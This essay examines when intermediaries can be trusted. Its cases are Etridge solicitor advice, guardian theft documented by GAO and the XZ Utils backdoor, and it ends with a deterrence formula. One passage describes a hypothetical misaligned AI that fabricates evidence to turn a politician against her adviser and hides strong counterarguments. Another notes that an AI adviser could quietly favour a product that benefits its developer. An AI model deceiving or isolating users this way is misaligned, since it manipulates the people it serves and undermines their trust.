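When a husband asks his wife to put up the family home as security for his business debts, English law also relies on advice from someone who may have little reason to object. The wife may not understand the risk, or may feel unable to refuse. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out what a bank must do in such cases. The rule covers anyone who guarantees the debts of a partner, or of someone else with whom they have a non-commercial relationship.

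The bank has to contact the wife directly, ask her to name a solicitor, and send that solicitor details of the debt and the proposed loan. If it suspects that her husband has misled her, it must tell the solicitor. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and make clear that she has a choice. The bank then waits for the solicitor's written confirmation that this has happened.

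The solicitor doesn't have to think the wife's guarantee is wise, and normally can't veto it. He should refuse to continue only in exceptional cases, where it is glaringly obvious that she is being gravely wronged. He may also act for the husband or the bank, unless he sees a conflict with his duty to her. The Lords allowed this partly because a separate solicitor would cost more, and they wanted small businesses to be able to keep borrowing against family homes.

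Critics say that such advice easily becomes a formality. The bank can usually rely on the solicitor's confirmation even if the advice was poor, in which case the wife remains bound by the guarantee and has to sue the solicitor instead. The bank therefore has good reason to obtain the confirmation but much less reason to care about the quality of the advice. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, recognised that someone can understand a transaction perfectly and still be acting under another person's influence. Belinda Fehlberg's *Sexually Transmitted Debt* (1997), based on interviews with people who had given such guarantees before *Etridge*, found that legal advice seldom changed their decision, because they were trying to save a marriage or the family's income.

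A private meeting still gives the wife a chance to say something she could not say in front of her husband. Researchers could test how much it helps by sending actors to solicitors' offices, some playing wives who hint that their husbands are threatening them. If the solicitors confirmed those wives' guarantees as readily as the rest, the critics would be right.

### Guardians who steal

A guardian has far more power than an adviser. A court appoints a guardian to manage the affairs of somebody who no longer can, and the guardian may control all of that person's money. In *Guardianships* (2010), GAO identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians over two decades. In the 20 cases it examined in detail, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. One guardian in Missouri had embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old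 man with Alzheimer's disease.

In six of the 20 cases, courts had failed to screen guardians properly and had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious money problems. In 12, courts had failed to supervise the guardian afterwards. GAO chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so the sample doesn't show how common theft is. In 2016 GAO reported that nobody knew how common it was, because courts lacked reliable figures even on how many older people had guardians.

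GAO also tested one safeguard, the certification of guardians. Its investigators applied in four states under false identities, one with a bad credit history and another with a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four states, and nobody discovered the deception. A court would still have had to appoint them, but a judge might reasonably have taken the certificate as evidence that someone had checked the applicant.

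Even less is known about theft under powers of attorney, which let people choose for themselves who will manage their money. The holder can usually act without sending accounts to anyone. That makes the arrangement cheap and private, but a thief may not be questioned until the owner dies and the heirs look for the money.

Courts can demand yearly accounts from guardians, or make them buy a bond, a kind of insurance that repays the estate after a theft. But accounts are of little use if the court files them unread. Minnesota employs specialists to audit them. These auditors find thefts, but without a comparison group the court can't tell how many thefts the audits deter. A court system could find out by copying the Gujarat experiment. It would tell a randomly chosen group of guardians that each has a 20% chance of a full audit, compare their spending with that of the other guardians, and then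 audit a sample of both groups.

### The helpful stranger at XZ Utils

A manipulator who can't corrupt an intermediary may be able to become one. Many computers running the Linux operating system use XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the tools almost alone. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

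In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. The following spring, other accounts with almost no history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the software.

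In February 2024, Jia Tan published a new version with a hidden back door, which could have let the attacker take control of many of the computers that installed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door a month later because logging in to a test machine was taking half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version. The attacker's real identity remains unknown, but the accounts that had pressured Collin probably belonged to the same operation.

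Either of the two maintainers could publish a release alone, so adding the second did not create a co-signing rule. If both had needed to approve each release, Jia Tan would have had to get the back door past Collin. Collin might have missed it, since part of it was hidden in what looked like test files. But another part was in the package for users and not in the public source code, so an automatic comparison of the two could have flagged it. Someone would then have had to investigate, because harmless differences are common.

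Two years of good work may not be strong evidence of loyalty, because infiltrators have a reason to stay when honest volunteers lose interest. Suppose one volunteer in 1,000 is an infiltrator, and that after two years 80% of infiltrators are still contributing but only 5% of honest volunteers are. About 1.6% of the remaining volunteers would then be infiltrators, 16 times the original share. Nearly all of those who remain would still be honest, and a project would be foolish to drive them away, but long service alone is a poor reason to let someone publish without a check.

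### Faking trust and destroying it

Jia Tan's approach fits a pattern that Porter describes in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (2024). People who need to rely on somebody look for ability, goodwill towards them and acceptable principles. A manipulator can fake evidence of all three, so even reasonably careful people can trust the wrong source. He may begin by persuading them that ignoring him would be risky. The complaints to Collin served a similar purpose by making his need for help look urgent just as a capable and friendly helper was available.

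Porter argues that correcting individual falsehoods may fail, or even backfire, once someone trusts the manipulator. He suggests attacking the grounds for that trust instead. If Peter's bank spent an hour explaining why no police force asks people to move their savings, Peter might conclude that the bank's staff were in on the crime. The bank may do better to have him ring the police on their published number and ask whether the officer exists.

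But manipulators use the same method against honest advisers, as Peter's fraudster did against the bank's staff. An online essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a more elaborate hypothetical case, in which an AI system that has given a politician excellent advice tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report, letters from voters and a remark by her chief of staff all seem to confirm this, but the AI has produced or influenced the evidence. When she asks for opposing arguments, it shows her the weakest ones.

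This scenario is hypothetical, but people can isolate a victim in the same way without AI. The politician cannot judge who is lying by how convincing each side sounds, but she can ask which side is willing to let her consult someone they didn't choose.

### What would make an AI adviser trustworthy

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should earn trust by demonstrating competence, making claims that others can test, and showing good intellectual habits. They also want technical records of where information came from. These could help the imaginary politician discover that her six confirmations all came from one source.

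These proposals come from researchers at Google, which sells AI systems, and they are an untested framework. They also leave room for an adviser that is competent and accurate but serves someone other than the user. It could, without saying anything false, recommend a sound investment fund that pays the adviser's developer a commission and never mention a cheaper one.

A second AI might expose this, but the essay about persuasive AI points out that it would need both the motive and the opportunity. A copy of the same model from the same company may lack the motive. Users should therefore ask the same questions about an AI adviser as they would about a human one, including who pays for it and who tests it.

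### Who selects, pays, re-checks and dismisses

Let *b* be what an intermediary gains by approving something that it should refuse, and *s* the future business that it would lose by refusing. Let *c* be the chance that someone independent discovers a wrongful approval, and *P* the penalty if they do. An intermediary that cares only about money stays loyal if

*c* × *P* > *b* + *s*

Whoever pays the intermediary largely determines *b*, and whoever selects it determines *s*. Re-checks raise *c*. The power to dismiss the intermediary raises *P* when held by a regulator or court that punishes disloyalty, but raises *s* when held by someone who wants the wrong answer.

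The table applies this to a pension adviser who earns £10,000 from a transfer. It assumes an introducer would stop sending clients worth £20,000 to an adviser who said no. The 2.5% chance of a re-check is roughly the share of British Steel transfers the FCA reviewed.

| Arrangement | Chance of a re-check | Penalty needed for loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fee only on transfer, introducer sends the clients | 2.5% | More than £1.2 million |
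| The same, with more re-checks | 20% | More than £150,000 |
| Equal fee either way, introducer sends the clients | 20% | More than £100,000 |
| Equal fee either way, clients assigned at random | 20% | Any penalty is enough |

More re-checks help a great deal, but a small advice firm may go bankrupt before it can pay even £100,000. Removing the reward for disloyalty is safer than relying on punishment. With random assignment, however, clients can no longer seek out a good adviser or avoid a bad one, so it suits standard tasks such as measuring pollution better than personal ones.

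Equal fees don't deter a guardian from stealing, because the gain is the money itself. If a guardian could take $640,000 with a 20% chance of being caught, deterrence would require a penalty as bad as losing $3.2 million. If the guardian could spend only $20,000 without a court's permission, a penalty equivalent to losing $100,000 would be enough. Laws that let brokers hold suspicious withdrawals set a similar outside limit.

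No penalty deters someone like Jia Tan, who could abandon a false name and lose nothing. The only protection is a re-check by someone the newcomer did not recruit, before the harm occurs.

The power to dismiss an intermediary is the hardest to assign. A person under guardianship can't simply dismiss a guardian who steals from them, so an outside body has to be able to do it, and the person needs a way to reach that body without going through the guardian. Peter has the opposite problem, because he can remove his daughter as his trusted contact and the fraudster can tell him to do so.

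Peter could agree in advance that dismissing his daughter takes effect only after he has spoken alone with a solicitor he has already chosen. The solicitor could not overrule him, so he could still dismiss her if she were stealing from him. She should not choose or pay the solicitor. The fraudster would then have to turn Peter against two people who don't depend on each other.
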